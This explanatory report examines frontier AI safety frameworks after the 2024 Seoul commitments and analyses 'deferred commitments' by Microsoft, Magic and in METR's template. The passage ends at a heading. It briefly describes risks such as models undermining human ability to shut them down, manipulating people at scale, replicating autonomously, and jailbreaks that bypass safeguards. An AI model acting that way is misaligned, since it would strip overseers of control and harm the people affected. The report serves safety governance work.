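# AI developers' promises to complete their safety frameworks as dangerous capabilities approach

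## What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for identifying, testing for and containing severe risks from its most capable models. The usual concerns are help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that can do AI research at the level of a human expert. The names differ (Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, Microsoft a Frontier Governance Framework), but the purpose is much the same. METR, a non-profit that researches the safety of frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed that September. By December 2025 twelve developers had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

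The expectations for what a framework should contain come largely from a May 2024 agreement. Several of the twelve developers published frameworks with parts missing and promised to write those parts when their models came closer to dangerous capabilities.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists nine American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu AI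 from China. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, reported that the British government added Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI on 7 February 2025, just before a follow-up summit in Paris. This brought the total to twenty.

The companies' central promise was to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which has eight numbered paragraphs on what the companies would do and what the frameworks should cover.

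The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They agreed to consider what a model can do, where people will use it and how well the existing protections work.

Each company promised to specify the threshold at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it. It also promised to monitor how close its models were to that threshold, explain how it had chosen it, and give examples of intolerable situations. Companies could define thresholds by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the protections in place or the setting of use. It should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold.

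The paragraph on mitigation has looser wording. Companies agreed to "articulate how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented" to keep risks within the thresholds. On a literal reading, a company can satisfy this by describing how it will choose protections, without naming them.

The companies promised explicit processes for a model that reaches a risk threshold. They would develop and deploy it further only if they judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, singled out this promise for praise on the day of the announcement and added that regulation would have to accompany it.

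The rest of the text deals with accountability. Companies would assign roles and resources for these measures, report publicly on how they were carrying them out (except for commercially sensitive or dangerous information), and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part.

The commitments are voluntary and cover only frontier models, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, as long as they explain the change publicly. In the same announcement, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that the industry must keep adapting its policies and frameworks to keep pace with science and society's expectations.

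### Thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and governance

METR found nine elements that recur across the published frameworks, and they fit fairly naturally into four parts: thresholds, evaluations, safeguards and governance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the twelve frameworks using slightly different categories, familiar from aviation and nuclear power, but covers largely the same topics.

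**Thresholds.** Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which describe a level of ability at which the developer thinks a model needs extra protection. A risk threshold instead states directly how much risk is too much. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a cap on how far a model may raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of economic damage. An ability is easier to test for than a probability of harm, which may be why most developers chose capability thresholds.

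Developers decide which abilities matter by working backwards from a threat model, a plausible path from an AI system to a catastrophe. In one of Meta's threat scenarios, small groups of people with low or moderate skill carry out complex laboratory work in biology. The developer then watches for the ability that would make this possible. Many developers sort dangerous abilities into several levels. Microsoft rates each one as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI uses High for abilities that significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical for abilities that open a new route with no precedent.

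Of the frameworks METR counted, only those from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds. Cohere rates how likely and how severe harm would be in the setting where a customer uses the model, and NVIDIA gives each model a risk score from one to five.

**Evaluations.** An evaluation is a test of what a model can do. Evaluators may ask the model expert questions, give it a long task to complete with software tools, or observe how much it helps a person do something difficult. A careless test can make a model look weaker than it is, so seven of the frameworks state an intention to draw out the model's full ability, a practice called elicitation. Nine include some rule on when or how often to test.

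Full testing is slow and needs specialists, so some developers start with a leading indicator, a quick early measurement they use to decide whether a model needs a closer look. Magic, a company that builds coding models, uses scores on general benchmarks this way and promises to test for specific dangerous abilities once a model passes a set score. Google DeepMind has "early warning evaluations" with their own alert levels. After adding protections, developers often do another round of testing, in which people try to break through the protections and the developer estimates how much risk remains.

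**Safeguards.** A safeguard is any measure that keeps a dangerous ability from being misused, or a model from being stolen or escaping control. Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover the security of model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. All twelve cover deployment measures, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs, limits on who may use it, and monitoring for suspicious requests.

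When no safeguard is good enough, the remaining measure is to stop deploying or developing the model. By METR's count, nine frameworks contain conditions for halting deployment and eight contain conditions for halting development. Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and G42 have both. Amazon, xAI and Naver have conditions only for deployment, so their frameworks don't oblige them to stop work on a dangerous model that stays inside the company. Magic and NVIDIA have conditions only for development, and Cohere has neither.

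**Governance.** All twelve frameworks contain some provision for oversight and for updates to the framework itself. At Amazon, the team that runs the evaluations reports any model above a threshold to the senior vice president responsible for the model, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers. Senior leaders then review and approve the plan for safeguards before release. Microsoft's staff discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months, and its Chief Responsible AI Officer reviews any update before the company adopts it. Under the version of Anthropic's framework in force in 2025, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes and the board of directors approved them.

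### How an ability leads to a protection

A conditional rule joins the four parts by requiring a particular protection if a particular ability appears. The protection may be a safety, security or governance measure, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Stelling and colleagues describe an ideal form in which both the danger and the strength of the defence are measured. When the danger reaches a stated level, the defence must also reach a stated level, and if it cannot, the developer pauses.

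*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by a large group of scientists, uses the example of a model that can meaningfully help novices create and deploy a biological weapon. If tests show that ability, the developer tightens security, restricts how people can use the model and monitors that use in real time.

The word "help" in that rule is hard to apply because a determined novice can already learn a good deal from textbooks and search engines. Developers therefore try to measure uplift, the extra ability a model gives a person beyond what other tools and public information provide. In the version of its policy that METR surveyed in March 2025, Anthropic considered people with a basic scientific background, enough money and up to a year to spend, but no specialist training. It asked how much further they would get towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon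 with full access to the model than with the online resources of 2023.

Evaluators can't run that experiment to completion, so they use safer substitutes. Anthropic ran trials to measure how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped novices, tested whether it could automate parts of acquiring a pathogen, and measured its accuracy on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Evaluators then have to judge whether these results show that the model has the ability described in the threshold.

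Measured uplift also depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore give large uplift by one developer's definition and less by another's, even if both ran the same tests. The user's expertise matters too. Microsoft's "high" level covers a model that gives meaningful uplift to someone with a general scientific education who wants to make a known weapon, or to an expert with a doctorate who wants to make a new one.

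Developers have already acted on rules of this kind. In February 2025 OpenAI judged that its research tool deep research, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that later that year several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. They could do so because the safeguards existed. A developer also needs a test to know that a model has crossed a threshold, and if it has no safeguards to apply when that happens, it can only stop.

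### The twelve developers

METR's survey covers the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Cohere (which sells AI to businesses), Naver (a South Korean internet company) and G42 (a technology group in Abu Dhabi). METR had analysed the first three companies' frameworks by August 2024, and its March 2025 edition covered all twelve. In the table, "by" marks the date of the METR edition in which a framework had appeared.

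| Developer | Framework | First published | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Version 2.2 in May 2025, version 3 in February 2026, version 3.1 by June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2023, as a beta | Version 2 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | By August 2024 | Version 2.0 by March 2025, version 3.0 by December 2025 |
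| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By March 2025 | None listed by December 2025 |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | None listed by December 2025 |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | By March 2025 | None listed by December 2025 |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | By March 2025 | None listed by December 2025 |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | By March 2025 | None listed by December 2025 |
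| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | By March 2025 | None listed by December 2025 |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | By March 2025 | None listed by December 2025 |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | By March 2025, as a draft | Final version in August 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | None listed by December 2025 |

Most of the frameworks were published around the Paris deadline. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in a November update, counted over half of them as announced in 2025. Since METR had all twelve by March, at least seven must have appeared in the first three months of that year. NVIDIA's seems to have been the last, because an earlier copy of METR's list includes the other eleven and names NVIDIA among the companies yet to publish. Anthropic also issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, after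 lawmakers in the European Union and California had begun to require such documents.

No further signatory had joined the twelve by late 2025. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes six that had promised a framework but not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing practices but had no framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight signatories that had not kept the promise, which is consistent with including IBM and Samsung.

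Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the smaller developers could leave parts of their first frameworks unwritten because the Seoul commitments set a deadline and listed the subjects to cover, but did not require a minimum level of detail. The commitments were also voluntary, and they allowed developers to describe how they would later choose safeguards and to revise their approach as the science changed.

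## What makes a promise a deferred commitment

A deferred commitment is a developer's promise to specify an evaluation, a safeguard or a governance rule later, usually when its models near a capability threshold. A developer might write, "When our models approach expert skill in virology, we will set rules on who may use them." That developer has committed to writing rules, but nobody can judge them until they exist.

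A complete deferred commitment has five elements: a trigger that starts the work, a description of what the developer will specify, a deadline, a responsible person, and a default for what happens if the work is unfinished when the developer needs it. A promise can lack several of these and still be a deferred commitment, but each missing element makes it easier for the developer to keep the promise without achieving much.

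### The five elements

The trigger is the observation or event that obliges the developer to start the promised work. A clause such as "We will write a security standard for more dangerous models" has no trigger, so the developer can always answer that its models aren't dangerous enough yet, and no fact would prove it wrong. The trigger also has to come before a model crosses the threshold. Otherwise, the developer starts writing when it already has the dangerous model.

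The developer also needs to describe what it will write, because "further measures" could mean a locked data centre or a staff training course. It can do this without knowing the details. When public agencies in California review the environmental effects of a building project before approving it, the California Code of Regulations' *Consideration and Discussion of Mitigation Measures Proposed to Minimize Significant Effects* forbids them to put off formulating the measures that will reduce the harm. They may leave details until later only if settling them during the review is impractical. The agency must then commit itself to the mitigation, adopt specific performance standards for it, and identify the types of action that could meet them. An AI developer could likewise leave open which filters it will use and fix in advance what they have to achieve.

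If a promise has no deadline, a developer can start the work on time and never finish it without breaking the promise. The deadline can be a calendar date, a set period after the trigger, or an event such as the release of the next model. Release is a poor deadline for dangers from use inside the company, since staff may use a model for months before customers do.

If the developer makes nobody responsible for completing the framework, the work competes with everything else for staff time, and no one has to explain a delay. Assigning it to "our teams" is hardly better. The developer can name a job title instead of a person, as long as only one person holds that job.

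The default probably matters most, because it limits the damage when the other elements fail. Without a default, a developer that misses its deadline has broken a promise but can keep training and selling the model. If the default is a halt, delay costs the developer money. A milder default might restrict the model to a few vetted customers. Californian courts have relied on defaults too. In *Friends of Oroville v. City of Oroville*, opponents of a project objected that the city had left the details of the stormwater and drainage plans until after approval. The court upheld the plans under the principle that an agency may defer details if it sets specific criteria that a project must meet to proceed.

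### Clauses that look similar

A deferred commitment most closely resembles a conditional, or if-then, commitment, but it only obliges the developer to start writing its requirements when the trigger is reached, whereas the requirements of an if-then commitment are already written. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example of an if-then commitment. The condition, which it calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance (perhaps above 10 per cent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. This person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A developer whose model has this ability may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely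 to obtain the weights. Anyone can read and criticise these requirements years before a model reaches the tripwire.

Some deferred commitments include a firm default. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* gives an example that someone might have written in 2020: "Pause AI development and figure out mitigations if" a model appears deceptive or misaligned. This commitment is deferred because the mitigations are still unknown, but the developer must pause in the meantime. It doesn't need a deadline, since the developer can't resume until it has figured out the mitigations.

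Discretionary language is a different weakness. "If a model scores above 60 per cent, we may require identity checks" names both the test and the safeguard, but the word "may" leaves the developer free not to act. Stelling and colleagues distinguish such wording from what they call "deferred specification", where the developer leaves safeguards undefined until the capabilities emerge.

To make a deferred commitment, a developer has to identify a particular gap in its framework and promise to fill it. A clause that only provides for revising the framework doesn't qualify. A developer that promises an annual review can keep the promise by reading the document and changing nothing. It can also use the review to take detail out. Stelling and colleagues tracked revisions by Google DeepMind and xAI and found that both had made some of their commitments less specific.

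Finally, a developer may state a research aim, such as "We are studying how to detect deception in models." If the research fails, the developer has broken no promise. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks tend to offer such aims for the risk of losing control of a model, and the median score for safeguards in that area was 6 per cent. Some of these aims are unavoidable, because nobody can honestly promise a discovery by a certain date. But a developer can promise to say by a certain date how it will use the methods it has, and to halt if they aren't good enough.

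A sentence is deferred if the developer has not yet written the content it promises, and discretionary if the developer does not have to act. A sentence can be either, both or neither, as these invented clauses show.

| | The developer has written the safeguard | The developer will write the safeguard later |
|---|---|---|
| The developer must act | "Above 60 per cent, we will require identity checks." | "Above 60 per cent, we will write rules on who may use the model." |
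| The developer may act | "Above 60 per cent, we may require identity checks." | "Above 60 per cent, we may write rules on who may use the model." |

The clause at the bottom right is the hardest for outsiders to hold a developer to, because they can't assess a safeguard that doesn't exist and have no grounds to complain if it never does. Other combinations are possible. "We will add tests for deception to this framework once our research has matured" is a promise to revise the document, a statement of research aims and a deferred commitment all at once. Its trigger is the success of the research, so the developer has no obligation to add the tests if the research goes badly, which is when the danger might be greatest.

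### What "approach" means

Many deferred commitments take effect when a developer's models "approach" a threshold. The word can refer to a measured distance, a forecast date or somebody's judgement, and a developer that doesn't say which leaves the trigger vague.

To measure how close a model is to a dangerous level of capability, the developer needs a test and a score somewhat below that level. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it, so that evaluators can see how a model is progressing. In its running example, a model reaches the cyberattack threshold when its code spreads through a network and causes damage 10 per cent of the time. A developer could define "approach" as a score of 3 per cent on the same test.

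Most tests measure the dangerous ability indirectly, usually by posing easier tasks, as the Carnegie Endowment explains. A model that fails these tasks is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may be either close to it or still far away. Developers can treat a pass as the trigger, which leaves a buffer. They still don't know how many months the buffer will last, because a score doesn't show how quickly the next model will improve on it.

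A developer can try to forecast when it will reach the next level of risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of that forecast. The choice of percentile makes a large difference to when work starts. For example, a developer might see a 10 per cent chance of reaching a threshold by April 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by July 2029. If it promises to start work a year ahead, it would start in April 2027 using the more cautious 10th percentile, but fifteen months later, in July 2028, using the 50th.

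Forecasts help developers plan how many security staff to hire, but they make weak triggers. The developer produces the forecast and can revise it, and outsiders can't observe that a model is "a year away", though they can criticise the forecast's assumptions if the developer publishes them. METR pairs its forecasts with scheduled tests, so a late forecast doesn't stop the developer from testing. These tests happen, for example, at each doubling of effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms).

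On the third reading, judgement, the promise takes effect when a committee decides that a model is close enough. Experts can consider evidence that no benchmark covers, such as a strange result in an internal trial, and can act before any benchmark score changes. But an outsider can at most confirm that the committee met. If the committee decided that the model was not yet close enough, no observation would show that the developer had broken its promise.

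Outsiders can check whether a dangerous capability is close only if the developer measures the distance with a test. The developer has to publish the test and the score that counts as close. It also has to say how it will run the test, because elicitation affects the score. Even then, outsiders can test only the models they can use. For an unreleased model, they need an auditor with access or must rely on the developer's own report.

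### One clause in three versions

The same promise can be almost empty or quite demanding. Here is a version with none of the five elements in usable form:

> "We will adopt suitable safeguards as models advance."

A promise to add suitable safeguards as models advance has no specific trigger, because models advance all the time. The word "suitable" leaves open which safeguards the developer must add, and there is no deadline, no one responsible for the work, and no default if the developer doesn't act. A developer could keep this promise by adding one filter, or do nothing and reply that no further safeguard is suitable yet.

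A second version is more informative:

> "When our models approach the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, our safety team will write rules on who may use them."

Readers now know which danger the developer has in mind and what kind of document to expect. They could reasonably ask the safety team how the work is going. But what counts as "approach" is a matter of judgement, and the team could take as long as it liked while the company kept selling the model.

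The complete version is longer:

> "If any of our models, released or not, scores 50 per cent or more on benchmark B, then within 60 days the chief security officer will publish rules on who may use it. The rules and filters together must prevent outside testers from obtaining usable weapon instructions in 1,000 hours of attempts. We will not release the model until we meet this standard. If we have not met it after 60 days, we will stop training any model that scores that high."

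If benchmark B is public, outsiders can run it on a released model and check whether the rules appear by the deadline. They know whom to ask and what should happen if the rules are late. The developer still hasn't chosen the rules, which may be sensible if it doesn't yet know how the model will behave. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers behind the frontier, has a similar structure. It calls for a halt if the developer can't confirm adequate security within four weeks of starting its full evaluation.

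A complete clause can still be flawed. Benchmark B might test textbook knowledge when the real obstacle is laboratory skill, or 50 per cent might be far too high. The clause also allows 60 days of training and internal use for a model that may already be dangerous. A more cautious developer would halt at the trigger, as in the imagined clause from 2020. Readers can find and dispute these faults because the clause is specific, but the one-line version is too vague for that.

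### Two hard cases

Suppose a developer's framework requires that, above a certain capability threshold, organised criminals must be unable to steal the model's weights. The framework lists the controls this will take, but the developer hasn't installed any of them. This is a conditional commitment rather than a deferred one, because the developer has already specified the safeguard and only has to build it. The danger can be the same as with a deferred commitment, since a model may cross the threshold before the controls are in place. But outside experts can already assess whether the controls would work and roughly how long they would take to install, which they can't do for a standard that the developer hasn't written.

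It is harder to tell whether a promise is a deferred commitment when the developer specifies only a result. Carnegie Endowment's example requires that a determined user "reliably fail" to get dangerous advice, but when it appeared in 2024 nobody knew how to make a model refuse such requests reliably. A reasonable test is whether two competent people would agree on whether a given safeguard passes, and "reliably fail" leaves them room to disagree. METR's example framework comes closer to meeting this test by requiring that thousands of hours of attempted attacks turn up no universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards generally. A developer that adopts a standard of that kind has specified the safeguard, even if it still has to invent the method.

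A developer that appears to have deferred its biology tests may have written a full set and kept them private for good reasons. Published questions can leak into training data, after which a model may score well from memory, and a detailed description of a filter can help people evade it. Outsiders can't tell a secret test from a missing one. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company's internal practice may fall short of its published commitments or go beyond them, so a thin framework doesn't prove that the company is unprepared.

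Whether a commitment is deferred therefore depends on what the developer has written, including unpublished work that the public can't see. If the published text promises that tests "will be developed", readers should treat the commitment as deferred until someone independent confirms that the tests exist. The developer can make this possible without revealing the tests by letting an auditor read the document or by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that can later prove the document existed when the code was published. The fingerprint would show only that the developer had written something, while an auditor could also judge the quality of the tests.

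## Evaluations and risk criteria left for later

A developer that puts off its evaluations may lack tests, criteria for which results are too dangerous, or a testing schedule. Microsoft has put off tests and criteria for two of the five dangers it tracks. Magic put off its detailed tests for dangerous capabilities until its models reached a certain coding score, and Naver put off deciding how often to test AI systems more advanced than today's.

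### How Microsoft tests its models

Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, revised in February 2026, Microsoft quickly screens a model for general ability before testing it thoroughly for dangerous abilities. It screens every model that counts as a frontier model under applicable laws, such as the EU's AI Act and the recent statutes in California and New York. It also screens any model it has fine-tuned using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If another company built the original and that computing power is unknown, the cut-off is a third of 10^25 operations.

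The screen uses benchmarks to test six abilities that Microsoft regards as precursors to dangerous ones: general reasoning; scientific and mathematical reasoning; reasoning over long texts; spatial understanding; autonomy, planning and tool use; and advanced software engineering. Microsoft chooses what to look for by working out how an attack might unfold and which steps would be technically hardest. If a model is too weak for those steps, evaluators can rule out the scenario early.

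Microsoft includes a benchmark only if the best models typically score below 70 per cent on it. The benchmark must also measure an advanced ability, rather than an application such as predicting financial markets, and have enough questions to allow for randomness in a model's answers. Microsoft uses the 70 per cent figure to choose tests, not to judge whether a model is dangerous. When the best models score above 90 per cent, a test can hardly distinguish between strong models. METR lists a score of 91.8 per cent for OpenAI's o1 on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, so MMLU would fail Microsoft's rule. SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, would have met it at the time, since o1 scored 42.6 per cent.

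This keeps the screen sensitive, but Microsoft has to replace benchmarks as models improve, which makes scores hard to compare from year to year. The framework also includes no score that triggers thorough testing.

Microsoft runs the screen during and after pre-training (the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data), after the later stages of training, and before deployment. It repeats the screen at least every six months because fine-tuning and better tools can make an existing model more capable. Whether six months is short enough depends on how fast models improve.

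A model that shows "frontier capabilities" in the screen gets a deeper assessment. Evaluators try to bring out its full ability by fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools or running several copies together, using resources that match a plausible attacker's. They record their assumptions and any doubts about the validity of the tests. Microsoft also uses outside evaluators to an extent that depends on the model's risk, and staff independent of the development team decide when to bring them in.

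Microsoft then rates the model low, medium, high or critical for each danger. On the autonomy scale, a low-rated model can do a few basic tasks that take a person less than an hour. A medium-rated model can do a few hours' work but needs help when something complicated goes wrong. A high-rated model can do several days' work and recover from such errors, or handle the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. A model rated critical can run the whole process of AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

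If a model is rated low or medium, Microsoft may deploy it under its ordinary rules for AI. For a model rated high or critical, it must add safeguards and test again, and the rating has to fall to medium or below. Senior executives or their delegates then decide whether to release the model.

### What Microsoft changed in a year

The first version, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), has the same two rounds of testing. The table shows the changes that affect when testing happens and what it covers.

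| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers tracked | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | The same three, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Models screened | Those that Microsoft was optimising for frontier capabilities or expected to have them, and any that took more than 10^26 operations to pre-train | Those that frontier AI laws cover, and substantially fine-tuned models |
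| Meaning of "frontier capabilities" | A significant jump beyond the best existing models in one of the six abilities, or better performance than theirs in most of the six | No definition |
| Repeat of the screen | At least every six months | At least every six months |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After a material change in a deployed model's risk profile |
| Discussion of improvements to the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |

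The missing definition has the largest effect, because "frontier capabilities" still trigger the deeper assessment. In 2025 an outsider could argue that a Microsoft model needed thorough testing because it had beaten its rivals in four of the six abilities, but the 2026 text provides no basis for that argument.

The old definition had a serious flaw, though. It compared Microsoft's models with the best existing ones, so a model that only matched those would not have triggered the deeper assessment, even if it could help a novice make a weapon. Microsoft's staff may now be applying a better standard, but they have not published one.

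Microsoft says it changed the timing of the deeper assessment to match emerging industry standards. A material change would include letting customers fine-tune a model. The six-monthly screen should still detect a general improvement in a deployed model, but it could miss a narrower one, such as when a new prompting method makes the model much better at laboratory advice without changing its mathematics scores.

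Some of the changes make the framework more demanding. Microsoft added a round of screening after post-training, which often produces large gains, and now promises to publish any material revision within 30 days. In the 2025 version, it promised to publish revisions when it adopted them, but only "where appropriate".

### What Microsoft has left unwritten

Microsoft intends to screen directly for dangerous abilities, instead of inferring them from general ones, as evaluations "mature further". It used the same words in 2025, and the only substantive change to the sentence a year later was the addition of the two new dangers to its list. Microsoft gives no criterion in either version for deciding when the evaluations have matured enough.

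This deferral is fairly mild. Microsoft already tests directly for dangerous abilities in the deeper assessment, so it has put off only using such tests as a first filter. The risk is that a model with an unusual mix of abilities never reaches the deeper assessment. For example, a model trained extensively on biological data might be poor at software engineering and spatial reasoning but dangerous in a laboratory.

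The gaps for loss of control and harmful manipulation are wider. Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down once it is deployed. Harmful manipulation is the ability to distort people's behaviour or beliefs strategically and at scale. Microsoft promises to assess its most advanced models for all five dangers and to rate each one from low to critical. It provides a table of levels for the other three, but for these two it states only, in a short paragraph, that it is "researching approaches" to testing before deployment and to setting criteria for acceptable risk.

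Those paragraphs alone state only a research aim. But Microsoft has promised to rate all five dangers, and it can't rate these two until it has written their levels, so the paragraphs and the promise together amount to a deferred commitment. Microsoft also promises to publish each model's risk classification, but it has no scale yet for these two dangers.

Microsoft's general defence is that the science is young. It argues that benchmarks of general ability are currently the most useful early sign of danger, and that describing thresholds in words gives it flexibility while methods develop. This is a good reason to keep the general screen for now, but a weaker reason to leave out the levels. Microsoft already describes its levels for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy in words, and it didn't need a mature test to write that a model can do "a few hours" of work. It could describe four levels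 of persuasive ability in the same way. Loss of control is harder to describe because it depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do.

By default under the framework, if Microsoft identifies a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce, it will pause development and deployment until its methods can. This is a strong promise, but it takes effect only after someone has identified the risk. A model could pose a danger of manipulation that Microsoft has no tests to detect, and the pause would never begin. Microsoft also prohibits customers from using its services to mislead or manipulate people, but that rule restricts use without measuring what a model can do.

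### Magic's coding score

METR quotes a clause from Magic's AGI Readiness Policy that applies if a Magic model exceeds 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a public benchmark of programming problems, at the end of a training run. Magic must then add "a full system of dangerous capabilities evaluations" and planned safeguards to the policy before it develops the model much further or releases it. If adequate evaluations aren't ready when a model passes that score, Magic will halt development until they are.

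Magic had decided to test for capabilities in cyberattacks, AI research, autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself onto other computers and keep itself running) and possibly biological weapons. It gave an illustrative level of danger for each. In biology, a model would reach that level if it enabled a non-expert to make a viable pandemic agent or an expert to make a new biological threat. Magic had not yet developed the tests, but promised to do so with advice from experts. It gave two examples of possible safeguards (training models to refuse harmful requests and monitoring their output) and promised to publish the full set by the time it had finished implementing the policy.

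When Magic chose the trigger, a leading model was already close to meeting it. METR had mentioned the policy by August 2024, and METR's reference score for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from that summer, is 48.8 per cent on problems from April and May 2024. Magic would therefore have to run the tests once its own models could program about as well. The exact comparison depends on the problems used, which the clause in METR's survey doesn't specify. New problems are added to LiveCodeBench, and a model may do worse on a later set.

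Magic also promised to test any model that exceeded the current frontier of coding performance before releasing it publicly. Alone, this promise would have the same weakness as Microsoft's 2025 definition, since rivals' progress makes the frontier harder to pass. The 50 per cent score is fixed, so Magic would have to act on reaching it even if its models were well behind its rivals'.

It is uncertain whether a Magic model has passed the 50 per cent score. In December 2025, METR still quoted the promise in its original future tense and listed Magic among companies that had not yet trained and deployed frontier models. This is consistent with no model having passed the score, but also with one having passed it inside the company and led to a halt, or to tests that Magic kept private.

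The most obvious objection to Magic's clause is that programming skill is closely related to cyberattacks and AI research but not to biology. A model could acquire dangerous knowledge of pathogens while scoring 40 per cent on LiveCodeBench. This matters less for Magic, which builds coding models, than it would for a developer of general-purpose models. Magic also decides for itself which evaluations are "adequate" and how much further work on a model is "substantial".

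The clause gives no advance warning either, because the company is not required to have the tests until a model scores 50 per cent, which also triggers the halt. But the prospect of a halt makes up for much of this, because it gives the company a reason to start on the tests earlier.

### Cheap tests first in METR's example policy

METR's draft policy for developers behind the frontier addresses the biology problem with a separate, easy-to-run test for each danger. The policy is a template and binds only developers that adopt it. They must start the easy tests immediately but may postpone the more demanding ones until their models become more capable.

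The simple benchmarks fall into two groups. Some measure general ability in answering questions, mathematics and programming, with limits set a little below the scores of the best models of early 2024. The others relate to particular dangers. ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench cover laboratory protocols, eyeballvul tests whether a model can find security flaws in software, and LiveCodeBench serves as a rough test for AI research. For these, METR leaves the developer to fill in the limits but supplies scores for comparison. On ProtocolQA, human experts scored 79 per cent and OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1 per cent. On BioLP-Bench, the average expert scored 38.4 per cent and o1 scored 33 per cent. The developer should set its limits significantly below such scores, because simple benchmarks are only approximate signs of danger.

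A model must stay below every limit, and the developer must not have given it special training on chemical or biological data. If any of these conditions fails, the full measures take effect. Evaluators then look for tasks that any dangerous model could do, and try hard to get the model to do them, including by fine-tuning it. If it still fails, they have good evidence that it lacks the dangerous ability. An internal committee and an outside organisation review the report and decide which dangers the evidence rules out. For any that remain, the developer must put the required protections in place or halt. The developer repeats the process at least every six months, and for any model that uses four times as much effective compute as the last one it tested.

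METR also provides for some warning before the full measures begin. The developer estimates how much computing power crossing each limit would take. A person in a named role, or a named team, shares forecasts with the chief executive and staff, and the developer discusses its scores with an outside auditor every three to six months. Neither Microsoft nor Magic has attached a comparable forecast to its deferred tests.

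The template is mostly a conditional commitment, because METR has written the later measures. But it has blanks for the definitions of the dangerous capabilities, so a company that adopted it without filling them in would have a precise trigger for tests of something it hadn't defined. METR also cautions that the later measures may be inadequate for companies at the forefront. It suggests that developers make these measures much more detailed "in an initial or updated policy", so they could add the detail later.

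METR offers a partial solution for tests that aren't finished. A developer can define the warning level by comparing the model with human experts, or by how much the model improves people's performance. For manipulation, Microsoft could decide now, for example, to rate a model as high if it is as persuasive as a professional negotiator, and settle the details of the experiment later.

According to METR, G42 presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if the model does worse on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that threshold. This spares a smaller developer much duplicated work, but any mistake in the other company's evaluation carries over to G42.

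### Naver's quarterly rule

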